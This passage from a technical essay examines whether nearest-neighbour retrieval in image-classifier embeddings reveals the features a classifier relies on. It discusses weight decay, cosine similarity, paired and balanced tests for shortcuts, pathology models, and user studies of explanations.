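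This bias is hard to correct for because its direction is not always predictable. When the team trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. Residual networks, in which extra connections carry a layer's input past it, favoured shape, even though they learned colour first. When each picture contained three objects and some questions were about how they compared, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape. Combining dropout with the Adam optimiser slightly reversed the usual bias in some small networks.

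Dominance in the embedding does affect which features a new classifier relies on. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished embeddings to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Researchers often fit a new head to a pre-trained network in this way, so neighbours may be a better guide to what such a head will learn than to what an existing head uses.

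### What training does to the scales

A defender of the neighbour check can reply that the scales are not arbitrary, because most training includes weight decay. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it favours some scalings of the same network over others.

In the cow example, suppose shape and background each reach the embedding layer as ±1. The layer multiplies each feature by its own weight $c$, and the head multiplies the result by a weight $w$. The network's outputs fix the product $cw$ at 1 for shape and 3 for background. For a fixed product, $c^2 + w^2$ is smallest when $c$ and $w$ are equal.

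| Version | Embedding | Head | Sum of squared weights | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (±10, ±1) | (0.1, 3) | 110 | cow |
| Rescaled | (±1, ±10) | (1, 0.3) | 102 | horse |
| Smallest weights | (±1, ±1.73) | (1, 1.73) | 8 | horse |

In the last version, the cow on the beach is 2 units from a horse and 3.46 from another cow. Its nearest neighbour is the horse, and the head also predicts "horse", so retrieval would correctly reveal the background's influence.

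Braun and colleagues proved that two-layer linear networks that compute the same function can have almost any pattern of distances between hidden activations. Minimising the total squared weight fixes all of these distances, and resistance to small random changes in the weights also favours networks with fixed distances. Good accuracy on new data does not favour such networks, so it is no reason to trust the nearest neighbours.

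Fixed distances can still differ from what the head uses, because they also depend on how strongly each feature is present in the input. Suppose shape reaches the layer as ±4 instead of ±1. The smallest weights for shape are now 0.5 in each layer, and the embedding is (±2, ±1.73). The cow on the beach is 3.46 units from a cow and 4 from a horse. Its score is still −2, so the head's label again differs from the nearest neighbour's, even though weight decay has made the weights as small as it can. This may be one reason why easy features still dominate in networks trained with weight decay, as Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2025.

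Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, make a stronger case for a link between distance and use. They argue that training tends to produce the relation

$$\mathbb{E}[zz^\top] \propto W^\top W.$$

The left side describes how much the embeddings vary in each direction, and the right side describes how strongly the next layer responds to that direction. If the relation held exactly, the embeddings would vary most in the directions the head weights most and not at all in directions it ignores, so neither error in the cow example could occur.

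The argument is that random variation in the training updates expands the embeddings while weight decay shrinks them, and that these effects balance at the end of training. In an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the entries of the two matrices exceeded 0.7 on test images and rose further during training. In smaller networks, stronger weight decay always improved the match.

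This is good evidence that distances in the last layer are far from arbitrary. But a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation between entries unexplained, and the test images came from the same domain as the training images. Ziyin and colleagues also expect the relation to be weaker in earlier layers, and to take impractically long to emerge when weight decay is weak.

In classifiers, an extreme form of this link is called neural collapse. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes it as the embeddings of each class concentrating around their mean, with the head's weights lining up with these class means. The head then in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) proves that neural collapse occurs under certain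 conditions in networks that end with at least two linear layers.

If the collapse were complete, all training images of a class would occupy one point, and the nearest neighbour would always have the class that the head predicts, even for a sketch. Retrieval would then add no information to the prediction, because a photographed cow and a painted cow would be equally close to the query. Real classifiers only approach this state. Yadav and Chaudhuri's CIFAR-10 network disagreed with its nearest neighbour on 12% of images, all from a familiar domain. Disagreement may be more common in an unfamiliar domain, and *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) proposes a method that realigns the embeddings with the head under domain shift.

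### Whether cosine similarity is well defined

Cosine similarity removes the effect of each embedding's length, but it doesn't fix the scale of one coordinate relative to another. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied the consequences in recommender systems that give every user and item an embedding and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings.

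If the training penalty applies only to the predictions, doubling a coordinate in all the user embeddings and halving it in all the item embeddings doesn't change the predictions or the training loss. It does change the cosine similarity between items, so that similarity depends on an arbitrary choice. If the model has as many coordinates as items, one version with the same predictions and loss gives any two different items a cosine similarity of exactly zero.

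Penalizing the user and item embeddings separately, which works like weight decay, makes the cosine similarities unique, but Steck and colleagues caution that they are not necessarily the most meaningful. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties.

Steck and colleagues suggest either training the model on cosine similarity directly or comparing its predictions instead of its embeddings. For a classifier, the second option would mean comparing scores. The score of the cow on the beach is 2 units from a horse's and 6 from a farm cow's, whichever version of the embedding the network uses. Distances between scores measure exactly how differently the head treats two images, but they cannot reveal any feature that the head ignores.

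Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from how the embeddings are trained. If training requires every embedding to have length 1, coordinates can't be arbitrarily stretched relative to one another, because that would change the lengths. CLIP and SimCLR, which use contrastive losses to pull matching pairs together, normalise their embeddings during training. Bouhsine concedes that normalising after training does not help. An ordinary classifier has a linear head on unnormalised embeddings, so the problem remains even if the researcher searches by cosine distance.

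The reply shows that cosine similarity can be well defined, but not that it will reflect the features a researcher cares about. CLIP, for example, still matched garbage trucks by their logos. A direction that no caption uses could also affect the similarity between two images, because CLIP's training never compares images with each other.

Whitening, which Cain recommends as a standard scale, also removes the arbitrary choice. It gives every direction in the embedding the same variance. If all four combinations of animal and background were equally common, whitening would turn both versions of the cow example into (±1, ±1). The cow on the beach would then be equally far from a farm cow and a beach horse, although background affects the score three times as much as shape. Whitening makes the distances reproducible, but it weights all directions equally, including those that don't affect the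 head's output.

A researcher could instead learn the weights from data. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) did this for text models with a linear regression on the differences between the embeddings of written measurements. The rank correlation with the correct answers rose from 0.36 to 0.48 for one model, but only from 0.33 to 0.36 on average across all models. Equal weighting explained part of the error, but most of the error remained with learned weights.

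### Comparing the head with the neighbours

A cheap check is to compare the head's prediction for each image with the majority class among its nearest training images. Anyone who has run the neighbour check already has the necessary embeddings, and applying the head to them takes almost no extra computation. The disagreement rate requires no labels for the new images, which is useful in domain adaptation. If labels are available, four outcomes are possible:

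| Head | Neighbours' vote | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The class affects both, or a confounder happens to favour the right class |
| Wrong | Right | The class dominates the distance, but the head gives more weight to something else |
| Right | Wrong | Something else dominates the distance, but the head gives it little weight |
| Wrong | Wrong | The same confounder may affect both, or the embedding may lack the class information |

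The cow on the beach belongs in the second row for the original embedding and in the third row for the rescaled embedding, where the background's weight is set to zero.

Some disagreement between the classifier head and the neighbour vote is normal, because the two can differ on images near the boundary between classes. The disagreement rate for unfamiliar images is therefore informative only when compared with the rate for held-out images from the training domains. If the head and neighbours disagree on 12% of held-out photographs and 35% of sketches, the retrieved images are a much poorer guide to the network's decisions on sketches than on photographs. Repeating the vote with several values of $k$ would show whether the difference depends on the number of neighbours.

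Agreement between the nearest neighbour and the classifier head is weaker evidence than disagreement. In the rescaled version of the cow example, both indicate a horse, yet the network relies on the background exactly as much as before. Without the labels, this agreement would look like a success.

Disagreements can also suggest which confounder to investigate. If the head classifies most of the disputed beach cows as horses but rarely makes the same mistake with disputed farm cows, the background is a plausible cause. The researcher can then change the background and see whether the prediction changes.

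## Testing which features a model relies on

When the classification head's prediction for a cow on a beach differs from the class of the image's nearest neighbours, the model may be relying on the background, but confirming this requires evidence from the model's output. A researcher can change the confounder, or find images in which it no longer correlates with the class, and see how this affects the predictions. These tests usually need data that a nearest-neighbour figure does not, such as labelled images from a new domain or two versions of the same image.

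### Accuracy on a held-out domain

The most common test is still accuracy on a held-out domain. It requires labels for the new images but no theory about how they differ from the training images, and without one the result can be ambiguous. Accuracy may fall only because the new images are harder. It may also stay high while the model relies on a confounder, for example if the model uses grass to recognise cows and the cows in the new domain also stand on grass.

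Results can also vary a lot between training runs. Wang, Nguyen and Sabuncu (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head*, report results for ordinary training on Camelyon-17, a collection of lymph-node tiles from five hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training images, the fourth is used to choose between models, and the fifth is used for testing. Accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from the fifth hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. Two networks trained the same way could easily differ by eight or nine points.

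Results also depend on the settings chosen for each method of training invariant features. Some early papers did not say how they chose these settings, so they may have used the test domain to do it. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. They gave ordinary training and eight alternatives the same budget of 20 random settings on each of seven image collections. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

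The table shows some of the averages when held-out images from the training domains decided the settings:

| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 67.0% |
| CORAL | matches the means and covariances of embeddings across domains | 67.2% |
| Domain-adversarial | matches the whole distribution of embeddings | 66.4% |
| Class-conditional adversarial | matches the distribution within each class | 66.1% |
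| Invariant risk minimisation | seeks an embedding with one best head for all domains | 66.0% |

DomainBed also tried two other ways of choosing settings, and no method beat the average of ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three. Several of these methods are designed to produce the overlap between domains that a t-SNE plot is meant to show. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not measure the embeddings, so we can't tell whether the methods failed to produce the overlap or the overlap did not help.

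The results differed on Colored MNIST, where colour is a deliberate shortcut whose link to a digit's label changes from domain to domain. Invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2% accuracy and ordinary training 58.5% when settings were chosen on images from the test domain, but both scored about 52% when settings were chosen on the training domains. Some settings removed the shortcut, but accuracy on the training domains gave no reason to choose them, because a network that uses colour does well there.

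The DomainBed comparison is now mostly of historical interest. Its networks for photographs and drawings were pretrained on ImageNet, and ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy on PACS. Teterwak and colleagues measured 97.0% for CLIP with no fine-tuning, which leaves little room for any method to improve. The 2026 results for pathology models such as Virchow2 and Phikon-v2 compare each model before and after invariance training, rather than two equally tuned training methods, so we can't tell from them whether DomainBed's 2020 finding still holds.

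A researcher without domain labels can still build a demanding test. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, grouped the embeddings of each class into five clusters and assigned whole clusters to different folds. They trained a linear classifier on four folds and tested it on the fifth, which contained images unlike those in training. They measured the classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive image above a random negative one.

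When researchers split the images by cluster instead of into random folds, the average AUC of their models fell by 0.02 on one collection and 0.23 on another. They link the larger drop to that collection's usual split, which has images from the same patients and slides on both sides. The clusters separate images by whatever most affects the distances between them, which could be the stain in one collection and the type of tissue in another. A drop therefore shows that the classifier does worse on images unlike those it was trained on, but not which difference is responsible.

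### Pairs that differ only in the domain

A paired test comes closest to the definition of functional invariance. The researcher takes two versions of an image that differ only in domain, runs both through the model and compares the outputs.

Suppose a classifier gives each tissue tile a score and predicts "tumour" if the score is positive. A researcher recolours six tiles from hospital A to look like hospital B's. As a control, they also recolour each tile to look like another slide from hospital A.

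| Tile | True class | Original score | In B's colours | Change | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tumour | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | tumour | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | tumour | 0.8 | −1.0 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | normal | 0.6 | −1.5 | −2.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | normal | 0.9 | −1.1 | −2.0 | 1.1 |
| 6 | normal | −2.0 | −4.1 | −2.1 | −2.2 |

The classifier gets four of the six tiles right in either hospital's colours, so accuracy does not reveal a problem. But four predictions change, two from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. The average score falls by 2.0, slightly more than the average difference between tumour and normal tiles in A's colours (1.9), so this classifier relies on the hospital's colours about as much as on the diagnosis. The control changes no predictions and moves the scores by only 0.15 on average, so the recolouring process itself does not explain these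 changes.

Reporting the size of each change as well as the average reveals changes that cancel out in the average. If B's colours raised the scores of tumour tiles and lowered those of normal tiles by the same amount, the average change would be zero.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a paired test to establish which of their models relied on a shortcut. They planted a signal, such as a hospital tag, in the training images of one class. They then took test images without the signal that the model had assigned to other classes, added the signal and counted how many moved to the planted class:

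$$P(\text{predicts } j \text{ with the signal} \mid \text{does not predict } j \text{ without it}).$$

They called a model "spurious" if this score exceeded 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every class and signal they tested. The score is easy to calculate and interpret, but it requires choosing a signal to test beforehand. It also counts only cases where the predicted class changes, so a model can rely noticeably on the signal and still score close to zero.

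The main difficulty is making the pairs. Recolouring a tile to match hospital B does not reproduce B's scanner or the thickness of its tissue slices, so a stable output would not show that the model ignores those differences. Pairing photographs with sketches is harder still, because a program that turns one into the other may also alter the animal. Real pairs, such as the matched PLISM tiles, avoid this problem. Running both members of a pair through a finished classifier would test the classifier's output instead of its embedding.

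Yajnik and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of twelve pathology models and two ordinary image networks, then altered the test images in eleven ways, including noise, blur, rotation and changes of stain. For each image and each permitted strength of alteration, they used an algorithm to search for the version that most damaged the prediction. Averaged over all strengths, AUC was about 0.4 to 0.6 for pixel-level changes such as noise and compression, 0.6 to 0.75 for changes of stain and colour, and 0.8 to 1.0 for geometric changes such as rotation.

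These figures are close to a worst case because they use the most harmful stain for each image. An ordinary change of hospital would not do that, so performance could fall much less. Yajnik and colleagues also scored predictions on the altered images against the true labels, whereas a direct measure of reliance would compare each prediction with the one for the original image.

### Test sets in which the shortcut stops working

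A third approach is to change the proportions of each kind of image in the test set without altering the images. Suppose 90% of the tiles from hospital A and 10% of those from hospital B show tumours, with the same number of tiles from each hospital. A classifier that recognises only the hospital would score 90% on a test set with these proportions. On a balanced set, with equal numbers of tumour and normal tiles from each hospital, it would score 50%.

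Kauffmann and colleagues used this method when they rebalanced the fish classes among pictures with people. The method needs no artificial images, but it needs a label for the confounder and enough examples of the rare combinations. If only 2% of each hospital's 5,000 tiles have the unusual diagnosis, each rare group contains 100 tiles and the balanced set can have at most 400. If every tumour tile came from hospital A, no balanced set would be possible.

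A balanced set also detects reliance only when it causes errors. For example, a classifier's score might be the sum of ±3 for the diagnosis and ±2 for the hospital. The diagnosis always determines the sign of the score, so accuracy is 100% on any mixture of tiles, even though changing the hospital moves the score by 4. The reliance would cause errors on blurred or unusual tiles, where the evidence for the diagnosis is weaker. CLIP's small loss of accuracy on the trucks with added logos was a mild case of this.

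Unlabelled confounders can also remain correlated with the class after balancing. If hospital A photographs tumours at a higher magnification, using equal numbers of images from each hospital will not remove the correlation between magnification and diagnosis.

### Removing the domain from the embedding

A researcher can also intervene inside the model by finding a direction in the embedding that represents the domain, removing it and checking whether the predictions change.

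In a simple version of the test, let $d$ be the average embedding of sketched giraffes minus that of photographed giraffes. Subtracting $d$ from the embedding of every sketched giraffe makes the two averages equal. If the head is linear with weights $w$, this lowers every sketch's score by exactly $w \cdot d$. In the earlier embedding with a small style coordinate and a large weight, $d$ has a length of only 0.1, but $w \cdot d$ is $100 \times 0.1 = 10$. The test therefore detects reliance that distances would miss, and rescaling the embedding doesn't change the result as long as the head compensates.

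But because the head is linear, $w \cdot d$ equals the difference between the average scores of sketched and photographed giraffes, so the researcher could have calculated it from the outputs alone. This makes the test a version of the class-conditional check that Veitch and colleagues derived, with the same weakness. If the sketches mostly show giraffes from the side and the photographs show them from the front, $d$ includes differences in pose as well as style.

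Another version trains a linear classifier to recognise the domain, takes the unit vector $u$ along its weights and deletes that component from each embedding:

$$z' = z - (u \cdot z)\,u.$$

One test deletes the component of an embedding $z$ along a unit direction $u$ that identifies the domain. This subtracts $(w \cdot u)(u \cdot z)$ from a linear score $w \cdot z$, an amount that can differ from image to image. The result depends on how the coordinates are scaled, because rescaling them changes which directions are perpendicular to $u$. The direction that best identifies the domain also may not be the one that affects the output, as Huang and Chang's experiments on decodability suggest. Even if that direction does affect the output, other traces of the domain may remain in the embedding after the deletion.

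If a researcher removes a direction from the embeddings and the original head's predictions hardly change, the head relied little on that direction. Good accuracy from a new head trained on the altered embeddings shows only that they still contain enough information about the class.

### Shortcut learning in 20 pathology models

Grisi and colleagues used direct tests of this kind on the 20 pathology models whose neighbour margins are given earlier, to check whether a model's nearest neighbours predict which features it relies on. They kept each model's embeddings fixed and trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict the diagnosis. Across the tests, they made the hospital steadily more predictive of the diagnosis, and so more useful as a shortcut.

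They measured the strength of the shortcut with Cramér's $V$, which is 0 when hospital and diagnosis are independent and 1 when each determines the other. With two equally large hospitals and equally common diagnoses, $V = 0.8$ means 90% of one hospital's tiles show tumours and 10% of the other's do. The sweep changed only how hospitals and diagnoses were combined, and kept the size of the training set and the totals for each class and hospital the same.

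Grisi and colleagues tested every probe on balanced tiles from the training hospitals and on tiles from unseen ones, and averaged the results of 20 random samples. If $a(V)$ is accuracy at shortcut strength $V$ and $\pi$ is the accuracy of guessing, the relative change is

$$g(V) = \frac{a(V) - a(0)}{a(0) - \pi}.$$

Dividing by the accuracy above chance makes weak and strong models comparable. With two classes, a fall from 60% to 50% removes all of the probe's accuracy above chance, while a fall from 95% to 79.2% removes about a third of it. The final score is the average of $g$ as $V$ goes from 0 to 1.

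Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation between the two measures:

| Data | Training hospitals, balanced test | Unseen hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| TCGA | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Tolkach-ESCA | 0.93 | 0.77 |

To see why such a link makes sense, suppose the diagnosis contributes ±1 to one coordinate of an embedding and the hospital contributes ±5 to another. Tiles with the same diagnosis from different hospitals are 10 units apart, while tiles with different diagnoses from the same hospital are only 2 apart. At $V = 1$, every training tile is at (1, 5) or (−1, −5). Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights gives the coordinates weights in the ratio 1 to 5, so the hospital contributes 25 times as much to the score as the diagnosis. The hospital therefore determines the probe's predictions, and accuracy on a balanced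 test set is 50%. If the diagnosis contributed ±5 and the hospital ±1, the diagnosis would determine both the nearest neighbours and the predictions, and accuracy would be 100%.

The correlations with the balanced tests are strong, but they have some weaknesses as evidence. On Camelyon and TCGA, the margin and the balanced test used the same tiles. On Tolkach-ESCA, they used different sets of tiles and the correlation was just as high, so shared tiles probably do not explain the result. Several of the 20 models also come from the same families, such as Virchow and Virchow2. Even if all 20 were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.64 would run from about 0.3 to 0.85.

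The lower correlations for unseen hospitals are expected, because accuracy there also depends on how well the models handle unfamiliar tissue and stains. The pattern was less consistent in a smaller test of four models on whole prostate slides. Only PRISM had a positive median margin, but MOOZY lost slightly less accuracy on the training hospitals. MOOZY lost 6.5% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 7.8% for PRISM and 18.9% and 24.5% for the other two.

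The Robustness Index, an older neighbour score, predicted the losses on the balanced tests about as well as the margin did. The accuracy of predicting the hospital by a vote among neighbours tracked the margin so closely on Camelyon that it must also correlate with resistance to the shortcut, at between −0.66 and −0.99.

The sweep measured how readily a new linear probe picks up a shortcut, not how much an existing classifier relies on one. Each model's embeddings stayed fixed, so every tile had the same neighbours at $V = 0$ as at $V = 1$, even though the probes relied increasingly on the hospital as $V$ rose. Nearest-neighbour retrieval can therefore be used to rank embeddings by the risk of shortcut learning, but not to tell which of two classifier heads on the same embedding relies on the hospital.

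Training a whole network end to end is a separate case, because it changes the embedding as well as the head. Grisi and colleagues compared the medians of 20 models and did not check whether the tiles with negative margins were the ones the probes got wrong. The margin also requires a label for each confounder, and they tried only the medical centre. A model with an excellent margin for medical centre could still be highly susceptible to an unrecorded shortcut, such as pen marks on the slides.

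### When retrieval is the decision

For some classifiers, the neighbours determine the prediction. A $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, outputs the majority class among the retrieved images and has no separate head that could weight the features differently.

Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, studied a smoother version that can be trained together with the network. Their Nadaraya–Watson head compares the query with a "support set" of labelled images and gives image $i$ the weight

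$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert)}{\sum_j \exp(-\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_j) \rVert)}.$$

The probability of a class is the total weight of its images. If a query is 1 unit from one giraffe, 2 units from another and 1.5 from a dog, the weights are 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, so the head gives "giraffe" a probability of 69%.

The effect of each image on the vote also takes only one line of arithmetic to calculate. Without the nearer giraffe, the probability of "giraffe" would fall to 38% and the prediction would change to "dog". Yadav and Chaudhuri had to retrain a network to measure the effect of removing neighbours. This calculation needs no retraining, but it leaves out any effect the removed giraffe had on the embedding during training.

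A transparent model need not be much less accurate. When Wang and Sabuncu's head used the whole training set as its support set, it made fewer errors than an ordinary linear head on three of five image datasets and slightly more on the other two.

Thumbnails of the nearest images can still give a misleading impression of the weighted vote. If five giraffes are 1 unit from the query and 1,000 dogs are 6 units away, the giraffes have 43% of the total weight and the dogs 57%, so the head predicts "dog" even though the five nearest images are all giraffes. A figure for this kind of head should therefore state what share of the total weight the displayed images have.

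Wang and colleagues later used the support set to discourage shortcuts. During training, they drew all the support images for a query from a single hospital, with equal numbers from each class. The hospital's colours cannot separate these images by class, so the network has to use other features. On the unseen Camelyon-17 hospital, this head reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for the same head with support from mixed hospitals and 70.3% for ordinary training. The best rival method scored 79.9%, but some of the rival figures come from other papers, so the comparison is not equally tuned, unlike DomainBed's.

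Wang and colleagues also examined the 20 nearest training images for each test image. With single-hospital support during training, the neighbours came more evenly from the three training hospitals, which they took as a sign of more invariant features. This result shows which hospitals' images take part in the vote. But the gallery again contained no images from the test hospital, so the neighbours could be evenly mixed even if the test hospital's features differed greatly from those of all three training hospitals.

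When Wang and colleagues replaced the vote with a linear classifier on the same embeddings, accuracy on the unseen hospital changed to 75.3%. The difference may partly be chance, because results varied widely between runs, but the neighbours explain a decision only when their vote determines it.

Retrieval does not show which features the retrieved images share with the query. If tumour tiles from all three hospitals contain the same kind of pen mark, the head may retrieve them because of the mark. Covering the mark in the query and repeating the vote would test this, and the change in class probability would directly measure how much the head relies on the mark.

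### Whether people notice the shortcut

A neighbour figure works only if the viewer can spot a problem in it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this for three kinds of explanation, using models with planted shortcuts. One kind ranked training images by influence, an estimate of how much the loss on a test image would change if the training image had more weight. A neighbour figure ranks images by distance instead, but in both cases the viewer sees a list of training images and has to work out why they are there. The influence estimates came from simpler linear models that imitated the original networks.

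When the input contained the planted signal, the top-ranked training images for a shortcut model more often contained it too. Someone who already suspected that a model relied on a hospital tag could therefore check by using an X-ray with a tag as the input. With ordinary inputs, a statistical test found no difference between the rankings of the normal and shortcut models.

The share of top-ranked images that belonged to the test image's class could also be higher for a shortcut model, because a tag that appears in only one class identifies that class perfectly. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this measure can give "illusory confidence". People look for essentially the same class match when they inspect a row of neighbours, so the row can look better even when the model is worse.

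They then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") according to whether they would recommend them for use. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
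|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map of important pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw a ranked list of influential training images gave a median rating of 3 on a five-point scale in every condition. They were less willing to recommend a shortcut model than people who saw only predictions, but without a warning they were just as doubtful about a sound model. The only group to reject the shortcut model had both a warning and scores for named concepts, which could include the shortcut itself. Medians can hide smaller differences, and nearest neighbours might have worked somewhat better than influential images. Still, the result does not support the idea that people will notice an unexpected shortcut by looking at training images.

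*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more hopeful view, with a subtitle stating that some explanations "may be effective" for finding unknown shortcuts. It proposes a common score for how well different explanation methods can detect them. A high score would show that the explanations contain usable evidence, but researchers would still have to test whether people notice it.

Adebayo and colleagues report that an earlier user study, by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen in 2021, found heat maps and similar explanations no more effective for people than showing them the nearest training images. Nearest neighbours may therefore be as useful as the common alternatives for some image tasks, but helping someone with a task is different from exposing a shortcut they do not expect.
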